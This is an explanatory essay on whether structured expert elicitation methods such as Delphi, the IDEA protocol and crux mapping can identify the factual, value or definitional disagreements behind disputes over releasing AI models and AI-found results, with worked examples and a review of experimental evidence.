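# Can structured expert elicitation find what disputes over AI releases turn on?

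## Release disputes, cruxes and the three methods

Structured expert elicitation is a fixed procedure for collecting judgments and reasons from several people and combining them. Researchers at the RAND Corporation, an institute that worked for the US Air Force, developed its best-known form in the 1950s. Companies have since used it to forecast technology, and conservation biologists have used it to estimate quantities that nobody has measured. The goal in most of these uses is a numerical estimate.

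In a dispute over releasing an AI system, or something an AI system has discovered, the parties usually know each other's conclusions but often don't know why they differ. They may expect different things to happen, care differently about the same outcomes, or use the same word in different senses. More evidence can settle a difference in expectations, but it does little to settle a difference in what people care about. If they are using a word differently, they only need to define it.

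### The range of release options

A laboratory with a new result, such as a proof or an algorithm, can publish it in full, in part or not at all. In October 2026 OpenAI published more than 300 mathematical results from an internal model. This worried some of the world's leading encryption experts, according to The Information's *OpenAI’s Math Breakthroughs Rattle Cryptography Leaders*. Google had taken a middle course in March, when it announced a quantum algorithm for breaking a common kind of encryption and offered a zero-knowledge proof, which can convince others that one holds a result without showing them how it works. Bischoff reports in *Why mathematicians are suddenly hiding research results* that the algorithm stayed secret for only a few days.

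When a laboratory withholds a result, outsiders have to guess at it. In late November, *Rumors swirl that AI models have already cracked math secrets* (Basu and Sabin, 2026) quoted the computer scientist Scott Aaronson, who was "virtually certain" that AI laboratories were withholding cryptographic "bombshells". Two days later, *Kobeissi says Anthropic’s cryptography result is ‘very significant’* (Constantin, 2026) reported that a US government source had described Anthropic's unreleased work as theoretical, and that MIT's Yael Tauman Kalai believed it won't threaten today's encryption. A laboratory can also restrict research before it has anything to publish. According to The Information's *OpenAI Tells Researchers to Steer Clear of Cryptography-Breaking Math*, OpenAI's chief research officer told staff to stop using its AI on problems that might break cryptography.

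There are more steps between closed and open when a developer releases a whole model. Solaiman (2023), in *The Gradient of Generative AI Release*, distinguished six levels of access: fully closed, gradual or staged, hosted, cloud or API (a channel through which customers' software sends requests to the model), downloadable, and fully open. A developer might offer the model only to vetted users, sell it to anyone as a service, or publish its weights, the numerical parameters that drive its behaviour. A model has open weights if anyone can download, run and modify them. Restricting a model to vetted users is one kind of structured access, which *A Multi-Tiered AI Accessibility Model (MAIAM)* (2026) describes as a controlled interface through which the developer can enforce rules, monitor use and revoke access. A developer can also take the steps in turn. One interviewee in *AI Systems as Digital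 Public Goods* (2026) proposed releasing research papers first, then offering an API, and releasing the weights last.

Open weights differ from the other release options because the developer can't recall them. A customer of a hosted model sends each request to computers that the developer or its host controls. As Solaiman, Bommasani and colleagues (2025) point out in *Beyond Release*, the host can therefore watch for misuse, limit the number of requests and block a user at any time. Somebody who downloads the weights can run the model on private hardware, where the developer can't inspect, repair or delete it. They can also retrain it to remove the safeguards and pass it on. If a danger comes to light a month later, taking down the original file doesn't remove the copies. A developer who keeps a model closed can still release its weights later, but can't reverse that release.

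Whether a model is open or closed does not by itself determine whether it is safe. *Beyond Open vs. Closed* (Bateman, Baer and colleagues, 2024), a statement by eighteen experts convened by the Carnegie Endowment, observes that a closed model without adequate monitoring loses its safety advantage, and that open weights let independent researchers find and help fix flaws. Someone who can download a model also may not be able to run it. Solaiman and colleagues estimated in early 2025 that running Meta's largest open model locally required at least $200,000 worth of chips. Bateman and colleagues want developers to weigh marginal risk, the risk a release adds to what people can already do without it, against marginal benefit. But the size of that risk depends on the baseline. A model may add a good deal to what a search engine offers and almost nothing to what last month's open model offers,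 and they leave the choice between such baselines to further research.

### What the word "safe" can hide

A crux is a question whose answer would change a person's position in a dispute. *Double Crux*, an entry on the reasoning forum LessWrong, gives the example of two people who disagree about whether a lake is safe to swim in. One believes there are crocodiles in it and the other doesn't, and either would switch sides if persuaded on that point. Much of what people say in an argument is not a crux. For example, an opponent of a release may cite a frightening test score but still oppose the release after learning that the score was wrong.

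The lake is an easy case because both swimmers mean the same thing by "safe" and both want to avoid crocodiles. Suppose instead that Ana and Ben, who sit on a company's release committee, are considering open weights for a model that is good at finding flaws in software. Ana says the model isn't safe to release. Ben replies that it is perfectly safe and that the company tested it for months. Ana says the tests prove nothing. They are making no progress, so a colleague asks them what they expect to happen in the year after release and what they would be willing to accept.

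Perhaps Ana expects criminals to break into many more hospitals, while Ben expects the hospitals to find and fix their flaws first. That is an empirical disagreement, a difference over what is or will be the case, and a trial at a few hospitals might change one of their minds. But perhaps they both expect, say, two extra serious break-ins and a thousand small firms repairing flaws they could never have afforded to look for. Ana thinks the benefit doesn't justify the break-ins, and Ben thinks it does. This is a value disagreement, a difference over how much outcomes matter or what risk is acceptable, and the hospital trial wouldn't settle it. They may also mean different things by "safe". Ana may mean that nobody can strip out the safeguards, and Ben that the model adds little to the tools attackers already have. Once they explain this, each accepts the other's point, and they find that both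 would vote for release. They had a definitional disagreement, an apparent difference that disappears once both sides use a word in the same sense.

Loose wording can also hide a real difference behind apparent agreement. Sabien's *Double Crux*, a chapter of a handbook on reasoning techniques, retells a story about Sherman Kent, a CIA officer in the 1950s. His analysts had all agreed to write "serious possibility" in a report, but Kent found that the probabilities they had in mind ran from 20% to 80%. Clarifying the wording in such a case brings out an empirical disagreement that nobody had noticed.

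Disputes over AI releases tend to mix definitional, empirical and value disagreements. Bateman and colleagues note that people use "openness" to mean transparency, access, freedom, inclusion and reciprocity, which can lead to disputes over definitions. They list how much releasing a model's weights matters for its harms and benefits as an open question, and that question is largely empirical. They class a decision-maker's tolerance for risk as a value judgment.

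People can also disagree widely on a factual question whose answer would not change the policy they support. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Results from an adversarial collaboration on AI risk* reports on a 2023 project that brought together people with opposed views of AI risk. One sceptic in the project held that a 1% chance of 60% of humanity dying called for the same policy response as a 25% chance, so the gap between those estimates was not a crux for policy for that participant.

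### Delphi, the IDEA protocol and crux mapping

In a Delphi study, a coordinator sends out anonymous questionnaires in rounds and shares the group's answers between rounds. Anonymity reduces the influence of dominant individuals. Norman Dalkey and Olaf Helmer developed the method at RAND. *An Experimental Application of the DELPHI Method to the Use of Experts* (Dalkey and Helmer, 1963) gave its purpose as obtaining the most reliable consensus of a group of experts. *Systematic Use of Expert Opinions* (Helmer-Hirschberg, 1967) described a version in which the coordinator invites anyone whose answer lies outside the middle half of the group's answers to defend or reconsider it. A Delphi study typically produces a median answer to each question and the spread around it, sometimes with the participants' reasons.

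The IDEA protocol is a modified Delphi in four steps (Investigate, Discuss, Estimate, Aggregate) that does not seek consensus. It began with Australian government requests for help with decisions on biosecurity, the defence against invading pests and diseases. *A Practical Guide to Structured Expert Elicitation using the IDEA Protocol*, by Hemming, Burgman and colleagues, says the discussion step is meant to clear up ambiguous language, promote critical thinking and share evidence. Each expert then makes a final estimate in private, and an analyst combines the individual answers into a best guess with a lower and an upper bound. The guide restricts the protocol to scientific questions and excludes value judgments, so organisers who suspect a value disagreement need a further tool.

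Crux mapping covers any method that searches for cruxes and produces a list of questions, with a record of who would change their view on each. One form is double crux, a conversation technique for two people from the Center for Applied Rationality (CFAR), an organisation that runs workshops on reasoning. Two people who disagree about school uniforms, for instance, look for a second disagreement, perhaps over whether uniforms soften class distinctions, where either person would change their mind about uniforms if they turned out to be wrong. Larger groups can do something similar in an adversarial collaboration, a project in which opponents agree on questions or tests that could change either side's view. CFAR warns that some people have no single crux, only something like eight partial ones, any five of which would be enough to change their mind. Sabien concedes that double crux has not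 been formally studied.

### Three tests of success

These methods differ in purpose and in the standards for judging them. A method passes the convergence test if polarization falls. Polarization here means only the distance between two camps' positions, not hostility, since opponents can become much more courteous without changing their positions. A method passes the accuracy test if participants' judgments end up nearer the truth, and the diagnosis test if it correctly identifies the source of the disagreement, whether that is a particular fact, a value or a word.

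Two camps' forecasts can move closer together while becoming less accurate on average, or further apart while both become more accurate. Suppose one camp puts the chance of serious misuse within a year at 5%, the other puts it at 40%, and the right figure is 10%. If both settle on 30% after several rounds, the gap disappears, but their average forecast rises from 22.5% to 30%, further from the right figure. If the right figure is instead 60%, and new evidence moves the camps from their original forecasts to 15% and 55%, both become more accurate, but the gap grows from 35 percentage points to 40.

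The wrong kind of convergence is a practical worry for Delphi. Dalkey (1968), in *Experiments in Group Prediction*, reported that the spread of answers shrank from round to round in most cases. Some of that movement may be conformity, which means moving towards the group's answer without being persuaded by reasons. Dalkey (1969), in *The Delphi Method*, recognised that convergence is unwelcome if it leads away from the correct answer, so he measured accuracy separately. When his student subjects gave similar answers before seeing anyone else's, their group estimate tended to have a smaller error. Agreement that appears only after people have seen the group's answer is weaker evidence of accuracy, since they may have copied it.

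Diagnosis can succeed without either of the other two. The participants in the Forecasting Research Institute's project spent eight weeks on their disagreement over whether AI would cause an existential catastrophe by 2100. The worried camp's median forecast went from 25% to 20% and the sceptics' from 0.10% to 0.12%, which comes close to failing the convergence test outright. Yet each side could summarise the other's arguments well, and the organisers could describe much better where the two sides disagreed. Scientists who have worked with their opponents report something similar. In *Reflections on adversarial collaboration from the adversaries*, about 34% of participants reported that beliefs had shifted and 24% that they had not, while about 41% said it was complicated, often because they had learned when each side's theory holds.

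The reverse failure, in which people agree without learning what they disagreed about, is familiar from committees. Ana and Ben could settle on access for vetted users because it lies halfway between their positions and they are short of time. They would not know whether they had disagreed about hospitals or about acceptable losses, and they would have the same dispute over the next model.

The diagnosis test is the hardest to apply because a convincing description of a disagreement may still be wrong. People can misjudge what would change their minds. Sabien acknowledges that two people may check their supposed crux and one of them may find that the original belief hasn't shifted. The best evidence for a diagnosis would therefore come from recording whose views changed once the question was answered. Most of the questions from the Forecasting Research Institute's project will not have answers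 until 2030, so its account of the disagreement is informative but largely unconfirmed.

Value disagreements change what one can reasonably ask of a method. In 1969 Dalkey described the prevailing opinion as being that value judgments are not true or accurate in any clear sense, and mentioned some evidence that people converge very little after feedback when they express personal values. If that is right, the accuracy test doesn't apply to a pure value disagreement, and a method will probably fail the convergence test. It could still pass the diagnosis test, which would be useful because a committee that knows it is divided over acceptable risk can stop commissioning evaluations that won't change anyone's vote.

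Release decisions also limit the accuracy test, because forecasts about the option not taken can't be checked. If a company withholds a model, for example, nobody observes the harm or good that releasing it would have done. A panel can still check forecasts that resolve whichever way the decision goes, such as whether a competitor will publish comparable weights within six months.

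## How to tell a factual crux from a value crux

Two reviewers who disagree about a release can borrow each other's assumptions, one at a time, and see which of them changes the verdict. For this they need a rough model of how a reviewer decides. Suppose a reviewer favours release when this score is positive:

score = benefit − w × p × H

Here p is the probability of catastrophe that the release adds, H is the size of the catastrophe, and w is the weight the reviewer gives it. A reviewer with w = 1 counts expected harm and benefit equally, while one with w = 3 counts harm three times as heavily as benefit. The value of p is an empirical matter, whereas w reflects the reviewer's values. Real reviewers can disagree about much more, but p and w are enough to show how similar arguments can have different sources.

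### The swap test

In this example, the benefit is 5 and H is 1,000, in the same units. Reviewer A puts p at 0.1% and has w = 1, which gives a score of 5 − 1 = +4, so A favours release. Reviewer B puts p at 1% and has w = 3, which gives 5 − 30 = −25, so B opposes it. If they swap probabilities but keep their own weights, A's score falls to −5 and B's rises to +2, so both change their verdicts. If they swap weights instead, A gets +2 and B gets −5, so neither verdict changes and their crux is factual.

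In a second case, A puts p at 0.3% and B puts it at 0.4%, with the same weights as before. A scores +2 and B scores −7. If they swap probabilities, A scores +1 and B scores −4, so neither verdict changes. If they swap weights, A scores −4 and B scores +1, so both verdicts reverse. Their crux is therefore a value, even though the same difference in values didn't matter in the first case.

Sometimes either swap alone would change one party's decision but not the other's. If the benefit in the first case were 20 rather than 5, B would favour release after adopting either A's probability or A's weight, while A would still favour release after adopting either of B's numbers. If the benefit were 2, A would oppose release after either swap, and B would still oppose it.

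| Case | Own scores (A, B) | After swapping p (A, B) | After swapping w (A, B) | Who changes verdict |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First case, benefit 5 | +4, −25 | −5, +2 | +2, −5 | Both, on swapping p |
| Second case, benefit 5 | +2, −7 | +1, −4 | −4, +1 | Both, on swapping w |
| First case, benefit 20 | +19, −10 | +10, +17 | +17, +10 | Only B, on either swap |
| First case, benefit 2 | +1, −28 | −8, −1 | −1, −8 | Only A, on either swap |

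The diagnosis therefore applies only to the decision being reviewed. The same two reviewers, with the same beliefs and values, can have an empirical crux over one model and a mixed one over the next.

If neither swap changes a verdict, the reviewers must differ over something other than p and w. If A adopts B's probability, A has the same p and w as B would have after adopting A's weight. If they agreed on everything else, those two scores would be equal, so A and B couldn't both keep their opposite verdicts. Suppose A expects a benefit of 20 and puts p at 0.8%, B expects a benefit of 5 and puts p at 1%, and both have w = 1. A scores +12 and B scores −5, and only swapping the benefits reverses the verdicts. The facilitator would then have to ask whether they expect different benefits or value the same benefits differently. They may also mean different things by "catastrophe", in which case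 their values of p aren't comparable.

Agreeing on the facts may not end a dispute, even when its crux is empirical. Suppose that A and B, in the first case, discuss the evidence and settle on 0.3%. A's score is now +2 and B's is −4, so they still disagree, and they now differ only on w. A would release at any probability below 0.5%, but B only below about 0.17%. Evidence ends the dispute if it moves both their estimates below B's threshold or both above A's. A panel that compromises on a middle estimate may just turn an empirical disagreement into a value disagreement.

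These break-even probabilities are also a practical way to find w. Few people can say how heavily they weigh a catastrophe, but a facilitator can ask them for the highest probability of one at which they would still release. The facilitator can work out w from the answer only if the reviewers have already agreed on the benefit and on H.

### Which questions would change people's minds

Once a committee knows that p is the crux, it has to decide what evidence to look for. Rosenberg, Karger and colleagues, in *Roots of Disagreement on AI Risk*, the full 2024 report on the Forecasting Research Institute's project, used two measures for ranking questions. Value of information (VOI) is how much a person can expect the answer to a question to change their belief:

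VOI = P(c) × KL(P(U|c), P(U)) + P(not c) × KL(P(U|not c), P(U))

U is the event in dispute, such as a catastrophe, and c is a yes answer to the candidate question. P(U|c) is the probability that the person would give to U after a yes. KL stands for the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which measures how far one probability is from another and is zero when they are equal:

KL(q, r) = q × log(q/r) + (1 − q) × log((1 − q)/(1 − r))

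Forecasters often score a prediction by the logarithm of the probability they gave to what happened. A question's value of information (VOI) is how much they expect learning its answer to improve that score.

One example in the report is a person who sees a 25% chance of AI causing an existential catastrophe by 2100. They think a certain question has a 20% chance of resolving yes, which would lower their estimate to 6.2%. A no would raise it to 29.7%. Using base-10 logarithms, the question's VOI is about 0.013. This is about 5% of the maximum for this person, which is the 0.244 they would get from a question that settled the matter.

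The percentage makes it possible to compare people whose starting estimates are very different. *Conditional Trees* (McCaslin, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2024) explains that somebody who puts a risk at one in a million can expect to learn very little. That person can assign at most a one-in-a-thousand chance to ever seeing evidence that raises their estimate to 0.1%.

A question about a grave event can have no value of information (VOI). In the Forecasting Research Institute's *adversarial-collab* dataset, a sceptic under the alias Eve gave a 15% chance to a set of severe cyberattacks before 2030, with at least one killing or injuring a hundred or more people. Eve put the risk of an AI catastrophe at 3% and would have kept it there if the attacks happened.

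Since VOI is an average over the possible answers, a dramatic but improbable answer adds little to it. Suppose the person with the 25% estimate sees a 1% chance of an event that would raise it to 90%. That change is much bigger than the fall to 6.2%, but the question's VOI is only about 0.004, a third of the other question's. Rosenberg and colleagues list such events separately as "red flags". One of them would have raised the sceptics' forecast from 0.1% to 1.3%, but the median sceptic gave it only a 0.2% chance. A committee choosing what to study before a decision should rely more on VOI, but red flags are more useful for deciding what should make it suspend access afterwards. They are less useful for open weights, because there is no access to suspend.

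Careless estimates can inflate the value of information (VOI). *The promise of conditional forecasting for parameterizing our models of the world* describes someone whose first estimate of 10% becomes 13% after they work through what they would believe if a related event did or didn't happen. The post treats such inconsistencies as a sign that the question was informative. But its formula would also give a positive VOI for someone who first said 10% and then said 13% for both outcomes, even though the outcome makes no difference to their estimate. It seems safer to let people revise their first estimate before calculating VOI.

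The other measure, value of discrimination (VOD), is how much two people can expect an answer to narrow or widen the gap between them:

VOD = D(now) − [P\*(c) × D(after yes) + P\*(not c) × D(after no)]

D measures the disagreement between the two people. It is the sum of the divergence of the first person's probability from the second's and the divergence of the second's from the first's. P\*(c) is a compromise between their probabilities of a yes, which the institute calculates from the geometric mean of their odds. The two people should expect to disagree less once they know the answer if VOD is positive, and more if it is negative.

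Rosenberg and colleagues illustrate this with Alice, who is 99% sure that artificial general intelligence (AGI) will arrive, and Bob, who gives it a 1% chance. Alice puts the risk of an AI catastrophe at 60% whether or not AGI arrives. Bob puts the risk at 1% now, 60% if AGI arrives and 0.4% if it doesn't. Their disagreement is about 1.28 now. It would fall to zero if they learned that AGI will arrive and rise to about 1.5 if they learned that it won't. The compromise probability of AGI arriving is 50%, so the VOD is about 0.5, or 40% of the present disagreement. Whether AGI will arrive has no VOI for Alice, because her estimate wouldn't change, but it is a strong crux between her and Bob.

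Neither Alice nor Bob believes the 50% probability used in this calculation. Alice is almost certain that the answer will bring Bob over to her view, while Bob is almost certain that it will leave them slightly further apart. If they had to decide whether to pay for the research, they would expect it to affect their dispute in different ways, which a single VOD figure doesn't show.

VOI and VOD also measure changes in belief, not changes in verdict. If new evidence halves B's estimate in the first case from 1% to 0.5%, B's score is still −10. If it doubles A's estimate in the second case from 0.3% to 0.6%, A's score drops to −1 and A changes sides. Before spending money on a promising question, a committee could check whether the answer might move any reviewer's estimate past their break-even probability.

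### Why disagreement can survive an honest exchange

One might expect A and B to agree about p once they have told each other everything relevant, and Aumann (1976) proved a theorem to this effect in *Agreeing to Disagree*. In the theorem, two people start with the same prior, meaning the probabilities they hold before seeing any evidence. Each then receives private information and forms a posterior, an updated probability. If their posteriors for an event are common knowledge, the posteriors must be equal. Common knowledge means that both know the posteriors, each knows that the other knows them, and so on without end.

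The proof starts with the set of possible situations that the two people commonly know they are in. The first person's information divides this set into parts, and their posterior for the event is the same in every part, so it equals the event's probability across the whole set. The same is true for the second person. With a shared prior, the event has only one probability across the whole set, so the two posteriors are equal.

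Aumann gives an example in which two people have a coin of unknown bias and start out thinking every bias equally likely. Each tosses it once in private. One sees heads and puts the chance of heads on the next toss at 2/3, while the other sees tails and puts it at 1/3. Once they exchange these figures, each can work out what the other saw, and both move to 1/2. If neither knows how many tosses the other has made, one exchange may not be enough, but they will eventually agree if they keep announcing revised figures. In a passage that Econlib quotes, Cowen and Hanson explain that a person's opinion is a powerful summary of everything they know.

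People don't behave like this. In *The Complexity of Agreement*, Aaronson imagines Bob putting the chance of useful quantum computers by 2050 at 5% and Alice replying that it is 90%. If they met the theorem's conditions, Alice should expect her reply to move Bob to 90% on average, not to 10% or 15%. Aaronson had suspected that real people fail to agree because the necessary conversation would be impossibly long, but he found that the number of bits they need to exchange depends on how closely they want to agree, not on how much they know. About a hundred times as many bits are enough for them to agree ten times more closely.

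The result doesn't require perfect common knowledge either. Pawlowitsch, Schrott and Toneian (2026) proved in *Delta-Epsilon-Common Knowledge and Quantitative Agreement Theorems* that people with a common prior can't disagree substantially if they come close to common knowledge, and extended this to noisy communication. *Tractable Agreement Protocols* (2024) offers procedures for reaching agreement that work without assumptions about probability distributions and need only a manageable amount of computation.

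Aaronson therefore takes the common prior to be the assumption to examine. Suppose two people watch the same four coin tosses, three heads and one tail. One started out thinking every bias equally likely and now puts the chance of heads at 67%. The other started out as confident that the coin was fair as someone who had already seen 98 evenly split tosses, and now puts it at 51%. They disagree even though neither has private information left to share. After a hundred shared tosses with 75 heads, their estimates would still differ, at about 75% and 63%. People estimating the risk of a catastrophe that has never happened have no comparable record to narrow their disagreement.

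The economist John Harsanyi argued that people who have always had the same information have no rational basis for different probabilities. Aumann noted that his agreement theorem might count as evidence against this view, since people who respect each other's opinions do disagree strongly. But they may also suspect each other of systematic errors in reasoning, so the evidence isn't conclusive. Aumann also concluded that reconciling people's probabilities, as Delphi does, makes sense if they are implicitly exchanging information, but not if their priors differ innately.

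Different priors, distrust or biased reasoning could therefore all produce disagreement that survives several honest rounds, so such disagreement doesn't prove that the dispute is about values. The theorem also covers only probabilities, so A and B could satisfy all its conditions, agree that p is 0.3%, and still vote differently because of w.

### When any one of several actors can release

So far A and B have been arguing over one joint decision. If several laboratories hold similar models or have found the same result, each can release without the others' consent, and the most optimistic laboratory decides for everyone. *The Unilateralist's Curse and the Case for a Principle of Conformity* (Bostrom, Douglas and Sandberg, 2016) gives a hypothetical example in which scientists accidentally create an airborne form of HIV. Most of them think publishing the discovery is too risky, but one disagrees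 and mentions it at a conference.

The unilateralist's curse is the tendency for such groups to act too often, even if everyone in them wants only the common good. In the model, an action has a true value, and each actor sees that value plus a random error. If each actor has a chance q of mistaking a harmful action for a good one, the chance that at least one of N actors goes ahead is:

1 − (1 − q)^N

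If the true value is −1 and the errors follow a normal distribution with a standard deviation of 1, a single actor has a 16% chance of going ahead. The chance that at least one actor goes ahead is about 50% with four actors, 58% with five, and 97% with twenty. It rises even though no actor is reckless or biased, because more actors means more chances for someone to be too optimistic.

Bostrom and colleagues suggest several remedies. The actors can pool their information, although this is awkward if the information is itself dangerous. Each can ask what the action is worth, assuming that everyone else has judged it harmful. If the true values also follow a standard normal distribution, each of two actors should then act only on an estimate above 0.54, and each of four only on an estimate above 1, whereas a lone actor could act on any estimate above zero. The actors can also defer to a majority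 vote, or to a law or custom that settles who decides.

The curse works in reverse when anyone can block an action. A company that gives each of ten reviewers a veto will hold back some models it should release, because the most pessimistic reviewer decides.

Bostrom and colleagues consider the objection that mavericks have done a great deal of good. They discuss the example of Daniel Ellsberg, who leaked the Pentagon Papers on the Vietnam War when most of his colleagues with access would presumably have opposed it. They reply that people may remember the successes of unilateral action better than its failures. They also suggest that deference to authority may once have been strong enough to offset the unilateralist's curse, and that this is less true of science today.

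The model treats all disagreement as error about a single true value, which limits how well it applies to release disputes. If laboratories differ only over p, pooling their estimates should help. If they differ over w, as in the second case, the laboratory with the lowest weight will still release even after they share everything they know. A vote would restrain that laboratory without correcting a mistake, and the choice of voters would need a moral justification. Bostrom and colleagues mention the possibility of including everyone the action affects, but they don't settle the question.

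### The objection that facts and values can't be separated

The swap test assumes that an expert can report p without letting w affect it. Some philosophers of science doubt this. Richard Rudner argued in 1953 that scientists make value judgments whenever they accept a hypothesis. Evidence never makes a hypothesis certain, so they have to decide how much is enough, and that depends on how bad it would be to be wrong. We want much stronger evidence that a drug doesn't contain a lethal amount of poison than that a batch of belt buckles has no defects. Philosophers call this the argument from inductive risk. Heather Douglas revived it in 2000 and extended it to choices inside the research, such as whether a borderline tissue sample in a toxicity study shows a tumour.

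The argument is clearly right about a question like "Is this model safe to release?" Suppose A and B both put p at 0.3%. A would say yes, because 0.3% is below A's limit of 0.5%, and B would say no, because it is above B's limit of 0.17%. A company that consulted them as experts would get answers that looked like conflicting evidence, even though A and B had identical beliefs about the risk.

Richard Jeffrey replied to Rudner in 1956 that scientists don't have to accept or reject hypotheses, because they can report probabilities and leave others to act on them. The IDEA protocol's restriction to scientific questions relies on something like this division of labour. Experts state that p is 0.3%, with a range around it, and the people responsible for the decision choose w. This moves much of the value judgment from the experts to the decision, where others can see and debate it.

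Asking experts for probabilities doesn't remove all the value judgments from their answers. Rudner anticipated this reply and pointed out that a scientist who reports a probability has accepted that it is the right one. An expert also has to settle many smaller questions before reaching a figure. Suppose a team runs 1,000 simulations of what might follow a release. Two clearly end in catastrophe and another six are borderline. Counting only the clear cases gives 0.2%, and counting all eight gives 0.8%, which is enough to turn A against release. A cautious expert may well count all eight, for the reasons Rudner and Douglas describe. The organisers also make value judgments when they decide which harms to ask about and what to compare the release with.

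An expert can also fold w into p without anybody noticing. In the second case, B believed p was 0.4% and gave catastrophe a weight of 3. Suppose B, being worried, reports 1.2% and claims a weight of 1. The score is still −7, since 3 × 0.4% equals 1 × 1.2%. But now swapping probabilities reverses both verdicts and swapping weights does nothing, so the swap test wrongly indicates an empirical crux. The company might then spend months testing the model when the dispute is about values.

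There are partial safeguards. Experts can give their probabilities before anyone asks how they would vote, and can forecast events that resolve soon, so that their record shows any habit of exaggerating. They can also report how they treated the borderline cases and recalculate p with those cases treated the other way. If the reviewers' verdicts stay the same, the hidden value judgment didn't matter to this decision. If the verdicts change, as with A and the simulations, the committee has found another question that it should answer openly. How well people can separate facts from values in real technical disputes is a question for field evidence.

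## Controlled experiments on Delphi and structured exchange

Aumann's case for Delphi depends on people exchanging information when they exchange numbers. Researchers can test this with questions whose answers are known. They ask everyone in a group for an estimate, show them what the others said, ask again, and check whether the second estimates are more accurate than the first.

### The Delphi procedure, round by round

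Suppose twelve security specialists are estimating how many hospitals criminals will break into in the year after a release. In the first round, each fills in a questionnaire alone. A coordinator works out the median answer, say 30, and the range covering the middle half, say 10 to 80. In the second round, the specialists see these figures without names and answer again. Anyone whose answer lies outside the range also writes down a reason. The coordinator edits the reasons and circulates them in the third round with the updated figures. A later round may add counterarguments.

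The rounds continue until the answers have nearly stopped changing, as Bolger, Rowe and colleagues (2023) explain in *Virtuous opinion change in structured groups*. The coordinator then combines the final answers, usually giving everyone equal weight. The specialists don't have to agree, which Dalkey saw as a way to reduce the pressure to conform.

Organisers have little evidence to guide them on details such as panel size. Published advice ranges from five people to sixty, and some real panels have had fewer than ten members and others more than a hundred. Bolger and colleagues calculate that a conventional experiment comparing panels of five with panels of nine would need 60 panels of each size, or 840 people. The two earlier experiments on panel size had at most seven panels of each size.

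### Dalkey's experiments at RAND

In 1968 Dalkey's team paid students, mostly from the University of California, Los Angeles, to answer questions such as how many telephones were in use in Africa in 1965. The students didn't know the answers but knew enough to make an informed guess. They worked in groups of 11 to 30 and answered about 350 questions in all. Between rounds they usually saw only the median and the range of the middle half of their group's answers.

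First answers to the same question often differed by a factor of 10,000. After feedback, the answers moved much closer together, but the median became only slightly more accurate. In one tally of 220 questions, the median improved on 89 (64% of those where it changed), got worse on 51 and stayed the same on 80.

The students might have improved just by thinking about each question twice, so Dalkey had two groups answer 20 questions again without feedback. In one group, the median improved on nine questions and got worse on nine. In the other, it improved on four and got worse on seven. In a comparison group that saw feedback, it improved on eight and got worse on five. When the first two groups finally saw feedback, the median improved on six questions and got worse on six in one group, and improved on nine and got worse on five in the other. Dalkey considered this clear evidence for feedback,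 but the differences are small for sets of 20 questions.

Dalkey also found that the further a student's first answer was from the median, the more likely the student was to change it, and the bigger the change. Students also made bigger changes when their first answers were further from the true answer, which they hadn't seen, but this effect was much weaker than that of the median. It suggests that the students had some knowledge they hadn't used in their first answers, though Dalkey couldn't explain how feedback brought it out.

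Moving people's answers towards the median can't by itself make the median more accurate. Suppose five people answer 200, 300, 400, 600 and 1,000, and each moves halfway towards the median of 400. Their new answers are 300, 350, 400, 500 and 700. The gap between the highest and lowest has halved, but the median is still 400, and it can only change if somebody crosses it. The mean falls from 500 to 450, which is more accurate if the right answer is 400 but less accurate if it is 600.

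In Dalkey's groups, this movement tended to make the average more accurate, because the students who moved towards the group were usually less accurate than those who kept their first answers. But the answers converged more than the gain in accuracy justified, so for a given spread of answers, the group's error was larger in the second round than in the first.

Among questions with a similar spread of answers, the median tended to be more accurate when the students as a group felt surer, though individual self-ratings didn't identify a more accurate subgroup. An organiser could therefore ask for confidence ratings in the first round, before the panellists have seen each other's answers.

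### Delphi compared with averages and discussion

Averaging everyone's first answers takes less work than running several rounds, so a Delphi study should be more accurate to justify the extra rounds. Rowe and Wright (1999), in *The Delphi technique as a forecasting tool*, reviewed the experiments that compared the two. Delphi groups were more accurate than the averages in twelve studies, less accurate in two and equally accurate in two. Compared with ordinary discussion groups, they were more accurate in five studies, less accurate in one and equally accurate in two. The review found no consistent evidence that Delphi outperforms other structured procedures.

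These totals count studies, so they don't show how large the gains were. Rowe and Wright also warn that the typical laboratory version differs from the original idea of Delphi in, among other things, the panellists' expertise and the feedback they receive. Dalkey's students, for example, had no special knowledge and usually saw only summary figures. Rowe and Wright suggest that a Delphi study run to ideal specifications might do better. That is plausible, but an editor's note published with their review, *Introduction to Paper and Commentaries on the Delphi Technique* (1999), says that the few existing validation studies often fail to describe the relevant conditions, so it is hard to tell which parts of the procedure improve accuracy.

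The evidence against discussion is weaker than the evidence for averaging. In one of Dalkey's experiments, ten graduate students answered some questions by questionnaire and others by talking until they agreed. The questionnaire groups did better on 13 questions and the discussion groups on seven, a difference that wasn't statistically significant. Dalkey also reports a study by Campbell in which students forecast economic indices. Two groups that had used Delphi then met to discuss some of their forecasts. One group made three out of four worse, and the other made four out of five worse. Two groups that had not used Delphi improved most of the forecasts they discussed.

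Recent experiments suggest that a group's accuracy depends on how its members discuss a question. In *Collective problem decomposition improves the wisdom of deliberative crowds*, Barrera-Lemarchand, Lescano-Charreau and colleagues (2026) put 500 people into groups of four to discuss estimation questions in a text chatroom and try to agree. The groups' agreed answers had an average error of 0.72 on a standardised scale, compared with 1.18 for the average of their members' initial answers.

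Some groups had mainly swapped and combined their initial guesses, while others had broken the question into parts. To estimate the height of the Eiffel Tower, a group might imagine a building of 100 storeys, allow 3.5 metres for each, and arrive at 350 metres, 26 metres off. Groups that broke questions down more made smaller errors, though the correlation was weak (−0.20). They had been no more accurate than the others before the discussion. In a second experiment, with 240 people, groups told to break questions down did better than groups told to combine their guesses. In a third, the method helped more when people used it together than alone.

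The chatroom may also have avoided a problem Dalkey saw in face-to-face meetings, where the person who talks most has too much influence. Each member contributed about a quarter of the messages, regardless of accuracy or confidence.

Breaking a question down could also help a release panel find the source of a disagreement. The security specialists could estimate separately how many criminals will download the model, how many of them can use it, and how many hospitals will still have unrepaired flaws. If their totals differ by a factor of ten, they can see which of these estimates accounts for the difference.

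### Learning, conformity and dropout

A panel's answers can converge because the panellists learned from each other, because they conformed, or because the dissenters left. Suppose 12 of 20 panellists put the chance of serious misuse at 10% and the other eight put it at 40%. The middle half of the answers runs from 10% to 40%. If six of the eight get tired of being outliers and skip the second questionnaire, and everyone else repeats their first answer, 12 of the remaining 14 answers are 10%. The middle half then has zero width, and the mean has dropped from 22% to about 14%.

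A coordinator can detect this by comparing the two rounds using only the people who answered both, and by publishing the first-round answers of those who dropped out. Laboratory experiments are a poor guide to how often it happens, because participants usually finish all the rounds in one or two sittings. A busy expert on a panel that lasts for months has many more chances to drop out.

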